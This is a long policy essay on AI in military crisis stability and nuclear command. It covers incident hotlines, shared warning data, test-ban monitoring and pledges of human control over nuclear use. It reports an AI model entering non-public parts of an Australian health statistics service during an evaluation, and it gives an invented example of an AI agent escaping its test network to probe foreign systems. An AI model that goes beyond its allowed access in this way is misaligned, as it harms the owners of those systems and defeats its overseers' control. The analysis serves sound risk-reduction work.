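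The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents offers a model for a notification threshold because it covers events that "could create a risk" of nuclear war, whatever caused them. The threshold for an AI channel could similarly depend on whether the other side might mistake the event for an attack. A small navigation fault that sends an uncrewed vessel towards a Chinese destroyer would then warrant an immediate alert, while a far more costly failure that affects only American bank customers would not. The sender would still have to guess how the event looked to the other government, and the two governments could make that easier by working through hypothetical cases in their dialogue.

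It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. According to EconoTimes, Bessent spoke of incidents involving a government's "SI models", a phrase that fits a language model that breaks into a foreign network better than it fits a drone or a targeting platform. Bessent and He Lifeng are economic officials, so civilians may well end up running the channel. The planned military memorandum might cover drones, but its public description does not mention AI. A fault in a military AI system could therefore go unreported under both arrangements, with each set of officials assuming that the other would report it.

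The false intelligence report of spring 2026 about a Chinese ship is a good test of the two arrangements. If American forces had boarded the ship and found no nuclear components, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that a chatbot's mistake had led to the operation. The incident would have involved both an AI model's mistake and a military operation against a Chinese ship. People outside the two governments can't tell which arrangement would have applied, if either.

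EconoTimes also mentions a civilian incident. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence, and a quick message from Washington would have been valuable. But the US government can report only incidents it knows about, so it would need a rule requiring companies to notify it first.

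### Unanswered calls

China's record with hotlines is poor. The American and Chinese presidents have had one since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008. For hours after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials could not get their Chinese counterparts to take their calls. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and restored them only after a summit in November 2023. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one.

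There are two common explanations, and better equipment would not address either. Chinese officers may lack the authority to say anything until the party leadership has settled its position, which can take hours or days. Chinese strategists also suspect that reliable crisis channels would encourage the United States to operate closer to China.

A written alert avoids part of the problem, because the receiver can read it without saying anything. The agreement could require only an acknowledgement of receipt, which a duty officer could send without political approval. China also has more reason to read an alert about a runaway American system than to take a call from an American minister who wants to complain. But a duty to acknowledge messages does not help when the faulty system is Chinese and an officer in Beijing must decide whether to admit it.

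### False alerts and secrecy

A government that has ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame the attack on an AI system that had supposedly escaped. A government could also send a false alert to see how its rival reacts, or to keep the rival's experts busy before an attack. A denial without evidence therefore offers little reassurance, as in the Cold War alarms.

A message is more convincing if it contains something that an attacker would not want to give away. Suppose that an AI agent is disrupting a satellite ground station that handles missile warnings, and that the victim's leaders put the chance that this is the start of an attack at 30%. The agent's owner could send instructions that let the victim shut it out. Suppose that an innocent owner would do so 80% of the time, and an attacker only 10%. If the instructions arrive and work, the chance of an attack falls to

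(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = about 5%.

If no message arrives, the probability rises from 30% to about 66%, above the 60% threshold in the earlier example. A channel that works well therefore makes silence more alarming, but an innocent government may be silent because it has not yet noticed the problem. If innocent governments sent such messages only 20% of the time, silence would raise the probability only to 33%. The channel should therefore let the victim ask whether a system belongs to the other side, as the Vienna Document lets a state ask about troops.

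The United States and Russia have a similar channel. In 2013 they agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for messages about cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. That was a reasonable use, but if a channel mostly carries accusations, governments will soon stop using it to report incidents they caused. Accusations and admissions should at least have different formats.

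The harder objection is secrecy, because an alert may reveal that a state has lost control of a system, how quickly it noticed, and which of its networks are down. An opponent could exploit this in a crisis, when the alert would be most useful. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that. An alert needs to tell the receiver only what it is about to see and how to stop it, and can omit the model's code, its training data and the purpose of the operation. Some states will still keep quiet and hope nobody notices, but the victim may trace the system anyway and would then have reason to doubt their next explanation.

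### What a usable message would contain

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the two countries have not agreed on which incidents to report or on what to do once a report arrives, as EconoTimes relays. He fears that one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. An agreed format would help with this, as it does for missile launches. The following message is an invented example between two imaginary states, A and B:

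> This is the first report under Notice 7, sent at 04:20 UTC on 12 March by A's duty officer to B's duty officer. At 03:05 an AI agent left the closed network on which we were testing it. It is now trying to log in to outside systems, possibly including your satellite ground station in the north. No official of A ordered this. We have high certainty that the agent is ours and low certainty about which of your systems it has reached. While it remains active, you may see repeated login attempts and short outages. You can block the four addresses at the end of this message, which the agent needs to reach you. We have not changed the readiness of our forces. Please confirm receipt. We will send the next report by 05:20.

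The message includes a statement on certainty because first reports are often wrong, as the American account of the Iran Air shootdown was in 1988. A sender who admits what it does not know can correct the message later without appearing to have lied. Like a launch notice, the line about what B may see gives B's operators the innocent explanation before they look for a hostile one. B's technicians can test the advice about the four addresses within minutes, but B has to take A's word that nobody ordered the intrusion. B can partly check the line about A's forces with its own satellites. B should not relax its own watch in the meantime, in case the message is a trick.

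This message went out 75 minutes after the agent escaped. That would be far too slow for a missile launch, but fast enough for a drifting vessel or a network intrusion, where confusion may last for days.

### Who would run it

The United States could give the work to its existing centre at the State Department, which is staffed around the clock and has experience with cyber notices. The centre would also need AI specialists on call and a fast way to reach the Pentagon and the AI companies. China has exchanged notices of ballistic missile launches with Russia under a 2009 agreement, so its military probably already has people who handle such messages. China would have to choose an office with the authority to send an alert at night without waiting for a meeting. That office would also need a direct line to the warning crews, or a message could get lost as Norway's did.

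Daily test messages would get officers in Beijing used to answering, at almost no cost. The two sides could also rehearse an invented incident a few times a year, since real ones should be too rare to provide much practice. At an annual meeting like the one between the American and Soviet navies, they could review past alerts, including any that were false or late. The leaders could ask their officials to settle these details when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami, expected in December.

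Even a well-run channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about the model in its health statistics service. The OSCE's network already links 57 capitals, including Washington and Moscow, and its members could agree on a format for reporting AI incidents without building anything new. But neither China nor Australia is a member.

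## Shared warning data and independent monitoring: three attempts

A message on a hotline contains only what its sender chooses to write, and a government that fears an attack may not believe it. Sensor readings can be more convincing, because the receiver can compare them with its own. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to show each other what their warning satellites and radars detected, but they never opened the centre they planned for this. France's 1978 proposal for a UN satellite agency led to an expert study but no agency. The network that monitors for nuclear tests works, even though the treaty that provides for it has never entered into force.

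### The joint centre in Moscow

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on 2 September 1998 to exchange data on missile launches. The first trial came early because of the millennium bug, a fault in programs that stored only the last two digits of the year and might read 2000 as 1900. Nobody could be certain how Russia's warning computers would handle the change of year, so the two militaries opened a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at an air force base in Colorado Springs.

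Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). They watched data from NORAD and had a secure telephone line to Moscow. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*, nineteen Russian officers were there over the New Year, while the two governments were quarrelling about Russia's war in Chechnya. The date change caused no false alarm. American sensors reportedly detected three short-range missiles that Russian forces fired into Chechnya, which showed the visitors that the screens were working.

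The crews in Colorado relied on American data. The permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow would have used both countries' sensors. Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the memorandum for it on 4 June 2000, and the White House published the text in *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000). For each ballistic missile, a report would have given:

- the launch time, to the minute
- the launch point, to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude (a minute of latitude is about 1.9 kilometres)
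- the general class of missile, such as submarine-launched
- the direction of flight, in whole degrees
- the expected area and time of impact
- whether there was one launch or several.

The two countries would have shared processed results without naming the sensor that produced them. They planned to start with launches of their own long-range missiles and most of their own space launches, then add their shorter-range missiles, and finally some launches by other countries. A White House official told reporters that the data would arrive in a minute or less. The briefing, which the American Presidency Project reprints as *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement*, also explains why the two governments wanted a shared room. An officer who was unsure about a launch could ask a familiar colleague at the next desk, and both would have had direct lines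 to their own commanders.

Reporters asked whether the centre would have helped with the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. The memorandum counted unarmed rockets as ballistic missiles, but its geographical rule covered other countries' missiles only if they were heading over or towards Russia or the United States, so it would not have covered the Norwegian rocket, which was flying towards Spitsbergen. Another clause required each side to report any foreign launch that it believed the other might misinterpret, and the official said that launches near Russia's borders would generally qualify. An American officer would therefore have had about a minute to judge whether Russia might misinterpret the launch. A fixed rule, such as reporting every launch within 1,500 kilometres of Russia, would be safer, and simple software could apply it.

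The centre would have been less useful if Russia suspected the United States itself. Suppose that a Russian alarm makes an American attack look 50% likely, and the American screen in Moscow shows no launch. An innocent United States would show an empty screen perhaps 99% of the time. An attacker would fake one, and might succeed 90% of the time. The chance of an attack would then fall only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) = about 48%.

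Data about a third country's rocket would be more persuasive, since the United States would usually have no reason to lie about it and Russian radar could check the direction of flight. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, also expected the biggest gains from sharing data on these launches. In *US and Russia nukes*, a 2004 report in The Christian Science Monitor, he estimated that the two warning systems would perform 20 to 70% better together than separately. That estimate concerns detecting launches, so it does not show how many false alarms the centre would have prevented.

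### Why it never opened

The memorandum left the governments to agree later on taxes and customs duties, and on who would pay for any damage, which they had to settle before construction could begin. In about 2001 Fox News quoted a Pentagon official, Philip Jamison, as saying that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. Jamison thought the centre could start testing at the end of 2002 if the governments settled this within two months.

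The tax bill is unlikely to be the only reason the centre was not built. It would have had a small staff of 16 Americans and 81 Russians, including 50 Russian guards and six kitchen workers, and two governments that badly wanted it could have found the money. But the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the resulting dispute over missile defence probably made Russia less willing to help Washington track missiles. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to redouble their efforts to open the centre, but nothing had been built when the memorandum's initial ten-year term ended in June 2010.

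The delay also affected a second agreement. In December 2000 the two countries signed a memorandum on notifying each other of missile and space launches, which would have added to the notices they already exchanged. According to the Russian fact sheet in the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000), the notification system was to be based at the Moscow centre, so the delay left it without a site.

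The temporary centre had avoided most of these problems by using an existing American building and American equipment for a few weeks. A new attempt could also use existing facilities by sending each side's data to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that already operate in Washington and Moscow. Officers from the two countries would no longer work side by side, but a permanent video link could replace some of that contact.

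### France's satellite agency

In 1978 only the United States and the Soviet Union had large fleets of spy satellites. That May, France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency within the UN system. Under the proposal, the agency would check compliance with arms agreements and investigate particular disputes (French Government, 1978). A state that felt threatened could request an investigation, but the agency would need the consent of the state being investigated. The Security Council could also request one.

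Austria thought the agency could help prevent nuclear war. In its reply to a UN survey, *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security*, published in 1979, it argued that governments in a crisis may misread their own satellite data because they expect the worst of an opponent. It said an independent agency could interpret the data with less bias and act as a "safety net for world peace".

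The General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea of an international satellite monitoring agency, with the United States and the Soviet bloc abstaining. Three years later, the experts completed their report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981). Dorn's *Peacekeeping Satellites* (1987) describes the politics of the proposal and summarises the costs of its three stages.

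| Stage | What the agency would have | Estimated cost in 1980 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A centre with 205 to 285 staff to interpret other countries' images | $25–30 million, plus any fees for the images |
| 2 | Ten ground stations receiving images directly from national satellites | $60–80 million to build, and $20 million a year to run |
| 3 | Its own satellites | $500 million to $3 billion |

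American prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so the first stage would cost about $100–120 million today. The United States warned in 1979 that the whole agency might cost as much as the UN budget, while the experts put the yearly cost well below 1% of world arms spending. Both could be right, because the UN then spent roughly half a billion dollars a year, about a thousandth of what the world's armed forces spent.

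The United States objected less to the cost than to how the agency would work. It expected that an agency requiring consensus would be paralysed, and that states would not accept majority votes on matters close to their security. It also feared public disputes whenever the agency and a government read the same images differently. Analysts often need secret information from other sources to understand an image, and the agency would not have it. If governments supplied their own raw images instead, they could reveal how good their satellites were and help others evade them.

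The Soviet Union objected that the agency would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament. In December 1982 the General Assembly voted 126 to 9, with 11 abstentions, to continue work on the proposal (United Nations, *Monitoring of international disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security*, 1982). According to Dorn, the Soviet Union and its allies voted against and the United States abstained. In *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* (Dorn, 1986), he suggests a simpler motive, that the agency would have broken the superpowers' monopoly. The Assembly did not formally consider the proposal between 1983 and 1987, when Dorn was writing.

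### What commercial images and AI would change

Commercial satellites have made the most expensive stage largely unnecessary. The UN experts wanted images with a resolution of about 3 to 5 metres for watching large areas and about half a metre for examining particular sites. The United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979) found that civilian satellites were not yet good enough, but companies now sell images at both resolutions.

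The study assumed that the agency would handle about 850 images a month, 600 of them close-ups covering 100 square kilometres each. At a rough commercial price of $20 per square kilometre, a year of close-ups would cost about $14 million. The study estimated the cost of a single satellite at $300–400 million in 1980 dollars.

AI would do more to expand the area the agency could watch. The experts planned to survey 15 million square kilometres twice a year. Planet photographs the Earth's land surface, about 149 million square kilometres, every day. Divided into squares 100 kilometres across, its pictures make about 14,900 images a day, far more than 285 people could study. If software falsely flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 149 false alerts to check each day. At an hour per alert, this would take about 19 people.

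An agency that buys images is vulnerable because governments can put pressure on the companies that sell them. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme. An agency could lose its supply the same way in a crisis, unless it had contracts with companies in several rival countries. Another problem is that military demand still dominates the market for images sharper than 50 centimetres and limits humanitarian groups' access to them, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2026).

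Even a well-supplied agency would be too slow to help with a missile alarm. The UN experts thought one picture every five to seven days might be enough before a crisis, and several a day during one. Such pictures could help governments judge a troop build-up over days or weeks, but would often leave the intention behind it unclear. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, commercial pictures of the assembled forces were publicly available, yet many governments still doubted that Russia would attack.

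The agency could also help an attacker if it published the locations of mobile missile launchers. To avoid this, it could leave launchers out or delay images of them for several days.

Parts of the first stage already exist. The United Nations Satellite Centre interprets images for UN agencies, and the European Union's satellite centre near Madrid does the same for EU members. Neither has a mandate to monitor the nuclear powers. The American objection to an agency that passes judgment is still strong, and cheaper analysis does not address it. A Swedish plan from the 1980s, which Dorn describes, offered one way around it. A European centre would have collected and processed the images, and each country would have interpreted them itself.

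### How the test ban network reaches a finding

The organisation that monitors nuclear tests divides the work in a similar way. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of those ratifications were missing in November 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The United States, China and Russia are among the nine countries, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Meanwhile, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has been building and running the monitoring network.

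| Sensor | Planned stations | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, radioactive gases |

The plan also includes 16 laboratories to analyse radioactive samples. By 30 June 2025 the organisation had installed 301 of the 321 stations (CTBTO, 2025).

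Stations send their readings over a secure global network to the International Data Centre in Vienna. There, software detects signals, works out which ones came from the same event, and estimates where and when it happened. One program, NET-VISA, uses Bayesian statistics to propose events that the older software missed. Human analysts then correct the automatic results and issue a reviewed list. Member states receive the lists and can also get the original data, which many of them analyse in their own national centres.

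North Korea's test of 12 February 2013 shows how this monitoring works. At 02:57 UTC the ground shook at the site of its two earlier tests. Ninety-four seismic stations and two infrasound stations registered the event, and member states had a first automatic estimate of its time, place and magnitude in a little over an hour, before North Korea announced the test. Analysts later put the magnitude at 4.9. Explosions push outwards in all directions, whereas most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault, so the two produce different patterns of waves. The head of the organisation said the event looked like an explosion and happened in roughly the same place as the earlier tests.

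Seismic waves cannot show whether a large underground explosion was nuclear. Evidence that the February explosion was nuclear came 55 days later, when a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the site, detected two forms of the radioactive gas xenon. Xenon-133 loses half its atoms about every five days, and xenon-131m about every twelve. Over 55 days, the first falls to roughly 1/1,400 of its original amount and the second to 1/25, ignoring any xenon added by the decay of other materials. The ratio between them can therefore be used to estimate when they formed. The ratio measured at Takasaki was consistent with a nuclear reaction more than 50 days earlier, and so with the February test, although a reactor can also produce these gases.

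The organisation did not formally declare that North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the data centre supplies its products without prejudging what an event was and leaves the final judgment to the member states. The centre may use agreed criteria to filter out events that look natural, but it does not call the remaining ones nuclear tests. Its analysts therefore never have to accuse a government that helps fund their work, and its members never have to vote on a finding.

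The rule can leave disputes open. In 2012 the Swedish scientist Lars-Erik De Geer used radionuclide data to argue that North Korea had also carried out two very small nuclear tests in 2010. Other scientists disagreed, and nobody had the authority to settle the matter, but they could argue about the same measurements.

The network also depends on the states that host its stations. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data for a time. The interruption itself aroused suspicion, and stations in neighbouring countries kept working, so a host could not hide much by stopping its data. A two-country exchange of missile data would have no stations in other countries to fill such a gap.

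The CTBTO had political advantages that the other two projects lacked. Its stations exist to detect nuclear tests, so sharing their data exposes little about anyone's spy satellites or missile warning radars. Its members also get useful data about earthquakes and tsunamis. Its technical task is also easier, because a government can wait weeks for evidence of a test, while a missile may land in half an hour.

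### Designing an exchange for AI-assisted warning

The Moscow centre would have shared conclusions without the evidence, whereas the CTBTO shares both. Raw readings from a warning satellite would let a rival check the conclusion, but they are too sensitive for most governments to hand over. A bare conclusion from AI that fuses many sources is easier to share but harder to check, because the receiver can't tell whether it came from a satellite, a radar or a doubtful intelligence report.

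A reasonable compromise would be to report what each type of sensor detected before any software combines the results. For example, a message might list one launch on infrared and nothing yet on radar. The 2000 memorandum would not have allowed this, because it kept the sources of the data secret. But naming the type of sensor gives away little, since each side knows the other has infrared satellites and radars. It also lets officers judge whether two warnings are independent.

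Fusion software could also create false confirmation. Suppose an American satellite mistakes sunlight for a launch and the report reaches Moscow, where Russian software combines it with Russian data. If Russia then shares the combined picture, the Americans' own mistake will look to them like a Russian detection. Each side should therefore send only what its own sensors detected. The planned centre would have made this fairly easy, because its design placed separate American and Russian displays side by side.

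Separate AI models are safer than a shared one for a similar reason. Both governments could study a shared model's faults, but they would also make the same mistake at the same moment. If two models built on different data disagree, officers know to look more closely. The governments could still test both models on the same old recordings, perhaps from retired satellites.

Protection from spoofing has to cover both the data and the sensor. The test ban network's stations attach a digital signature to their data, which lets the centre detect any change in transit to Vienna, but a signature cannot show that the sensor detected something real or that its owner was honest. Faking the 2013 explosion would have required matching signals at dozens of stations in different countries. In a bilateral exchange, one government owns all the sensors behind each feed and could falsify all their data together.

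Each side could check some of the other's reports, because it knows exactly when and where it launched its own missiles. Years of accurate reports would show that the other side's system works, but they would not rule out a lie on the day of an attack. AI can now forge satellite pictures convincingly, so an agency could ask companies to digitally sign images aboard the satellite, and it could compare two companies' pictures of the same place.

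The governments would also have to decide who may see the data. The Moscow memorandum barred each side from passing the other's information to anyone else without permission, while France wanted to open its agency to every UN member. The White House official said launch data matter for only a few tens of minutes. The governments could therefore keep live reports to themselves and release some later, so that other countries could check how well the system worked. A new agreement should also specify whether either side may train AI on the data it receives. The memorandum allowed each side to use the data only for the purposes of the exchange, which would presumably rule out training a targeting system, but a violation would be very hard to prove.

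### What shared data gives away

The most serious objection to sharing warning data is that it reveals the weaknesses of a country's sensors. If Russia launches a missile and the shared American data do not show it, Russia has found a gap in American coverage. The timing and precision of the reports also reveal how fast the system works and how accurately it can locate a launch.

AI adds to this risk because a rival could vary its test launches slightly and note how the software classified each one. Each shared report would then help the rival learn how to make a missile look like a space rocket. Sharing confidence scores would help it much more, because it could see which changes lowered the software's confidence even when the classification stayed the same.

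Filtering reduces the risk, and the officials who negotiated the Moscow centre thought filtered data would be enough to prevent a false warning of attack. The Norwegian rocket incident supports their view. A launch point accurate to about two kilometres would have placed the rocket on Andøya rather than on a submarine at sea, and a direction in whole degrees would have shown it flying north. Neither figure would have revealed the full accuracy of American sensors. For AI-assisted reports, the two sides could round the numbers in the same way and replace exact confidence scores with two levels, "confirmed" and "unconfirmed".

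But the more a government filters, the harder it is to interpret an empty screen. The Moscow centre would not have shown an Israeli launch that was heading away from Russia, for example. A Russian officer who saw such a launch on radar and nothing on the American screen could not have known whether the Americans had missed it, filtered it out or hidden it. The two sides could reduce the confusion by agreeing on exact rules for what they leave out, and by sending a signal every minute to show that the feed is still running. They could also let an officer ask about a particular launch and get a yes or no. A rival could use those questions to probe the sensors too, so the agreement would need to limit how often each side may ask.

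## The pledge that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and calls the result a "broad but loose consensus". The other two states are Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea, whose 2022 nuclear law requires its forces to strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers their command system.

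The seven statements differ in how much of the process they reserve for humans. A leader can promise to make the final decision personally and still rely on software to select the intelligence and list the options.

### From the 2022 statements to the UN vote

In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems used. That August the United States, Britain and France went further in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" is the more demanding word because it covers the intelligence and warnings that a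 leader relies on before giving the order, while "executing" covers what happens afterwards.

Nearly 60 countries endorsed almost the same promise at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but declined to sign, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. Two months later President Xi and President Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but did not mention informing or executing that decision. China was evidently readier to promise a human decision than human involvement in everything that leads up to one, though it may have disliked other parts of the Seoul document.

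Mexico then took the subject to the United Nations. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution is not binding, but in it the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over all nuclear command, control and communications, including any systems that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies for doing this and to state that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

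The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for the principle, though seven of them profess it. A United Nations press release lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*.

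France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected in its *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025) that the resolution gave too little weight to the possible benefits of AI, and restated the 2022 promise. The objection is partly fair. The resolution mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not software that could expose a false alarm. Washington probably had a broader reason too. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime". This concern cannot explain the British and French votes, since neither country opposed the companion resolution.

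Some supporters worried that a rule about who may launch nuclear weapons seems to accept that someone may launch them. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had not voted for a "license for any use or threat of use".

The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. RSIS thinks the resolution is mainly useful as a platform for further talks.

### Russia and the conferences of 2026

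Russia accepts human control in principle but resists international wording about it. In December 2024 comments to the UN, quoted by the Arms Control Association, Russia called human control of AI-enabled weapons "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. It opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" or "explainability" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The same objection may explain its vote against resolution 80/23, which does not define "human control and oversight" either.

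Russia was more specific about nuclear weapons in its report to the NPT review conference in spring 2026, saying that human judgment plays "a decisive role" and that the country's highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. Even this statement could allow arrangements that other governments would find alarming. By most accounts, if the Soviet-built Perimeter system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, humans would still decide whether to retaliate, but they would be a few duty officers in a bunker rather than the leaders Russia described.

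The Trump administration also kept the American promise in its 2026 report to the conference, but changed the wording. In 2022 the Biden administration had promised a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The new text promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing them. This may require less, although "in all cases" sounds stricter, because one person somewhere in the chain might be enough, whereas the older text required a person at every critical step.

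The conference could have turned these national promises into a joint one. It failed in May, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had (Perera, 2026, *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*). The national reports remain public, but each government can revise its own without asking the others.

In July, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts met at Castel Gandolfo and issued an appeal from Rome. They called on governments to act now, with help from AI developers, to avoid recklessly bringing AI into nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association endorsed the appeal and wants the major nuclear-armed states to jointly promise effective human control, ideally in a binding agreement. It also wants them to declare that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. This is a much bigger request because a state that relies on nuclear weapons against a stronger conventional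 army would have to change its strategy.

The strongest international support for human control has come from countries without nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB, says the treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced them anyway, citing a new French law that expands compensation for victims of nuclear tests, though compensation does not require France to change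 how it would fight a nuclear war.

The parties also made their 15-member Scientific Advisory Group permanent, as Perera notes. The group could study what human control means in practice, although the states that run the relevant systems are unlikely to tell it much.

### The Trump-Xi understanding

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 goes beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne carries the account that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on the television channel CNBC the next day. Bessent, who used the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI), described the agreement in three ways:

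- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different rules. The first applies to every military decision, while the other two apply only to major ones. An officer who released a swarm of drones to hunt for targets for a week would satisfy the third rule, because a human launched the operation, but might well break the second. Nobody has said publicly what makes an action "major". A drone firing back at a harassing aircraft probably would not count as major, even though this could start a crisis.

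China's published statements, including Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI, are consistent with Bessent's account but do not confirm its details. A Chinese white paper of November 2025, which the Arms Control Association quotes, said that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. So China had already accepted a principle that covers conventional weapons, but in language too general to show whether China agrees with Washington about autonomous operations. The two presidents could settle this by publishing a joint text at the G20 summit in Miami.

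The wider reach is valuable because conventional strikes can also lead to nuclear war, but requiring only that a human be "involved" is a low standard. Officers approved the American strikes on Iran in February 2026, including the one that hit the school in Minab, and an analyst approved the chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship.

### What a human decision leaves to software

A state could use AI in at least four parts of its nuclear work: warning, launch authority, planning and targeting. Launch authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Planning produces the options a leader can choose from, and targeting selects what each weapon would hit. The table gives one reading of the main texts, several of which are vague enough that a government could read them differently.

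| Text | Launch authority | Warning | Planning and targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes, where critical to informing a decision | Probably, since the options inform the decision |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Yes, where part of nuclear command and control | Only where part of nuclear command and control |
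| India, February 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| US report, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Russian report, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026, as Bessent described it | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

All seven texts cover launch authority, which leaders are least likely to give up. AI is much more likely to enter the other three activities. The European Leadership Network (2025) thinks the five recognised nuclear powers are considering AI for functions that could affect nuclear decisions directly or indirectly. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, including the interpretation of large data streams.

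Selecting evidence can be enough to change a decision. Suppose that a president thinks there is a 10% chance that an opponent is about to attack, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ten independent reports arrive. Four are alarming, and each is twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. The other six are reassuring, and each is half as likely to appear if an attack is coming. Together, the ten reports multiply the odds by

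2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/4,

so the chance of an attack falls to about 3%. Now suppose that software puts only the four alarming reports in the summary and the president takes them for the full picture. They multiply the odds by 16, and the chance rises to 64%. That is above the 60% threshold for striking first in the earlier example. Every report in the summary is accurate and the president alone gives the order, so nobody has broken the Biden-Xi promise.

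The 2022 promise applies here, because choosing the reports is critical to informing the decision. But it does not specify what the human has to do. An analyst could read all ten reports, check a sample, or approve the summary after a glance. The usual American definition of a human "in the loop" does not help much, because the Pentagon wrote it in 2012 for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target, and an analyst who approves a summary is not authorising an attack.

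Kimball warns of a similar problem with options: algorithms may give commanders under pressure menus of responses that neglect more creative solutions. If a menu lists five kinds of strike but doesn't propose waiting or telephoning the opponent, the leader can still refuse all five, but has to think of an alternative alone and within minutes. Human staff can write bad menus too, as American nuclear planners did for much of the Cold War, but the planners' colleagues could at least ask them why they had left something out.

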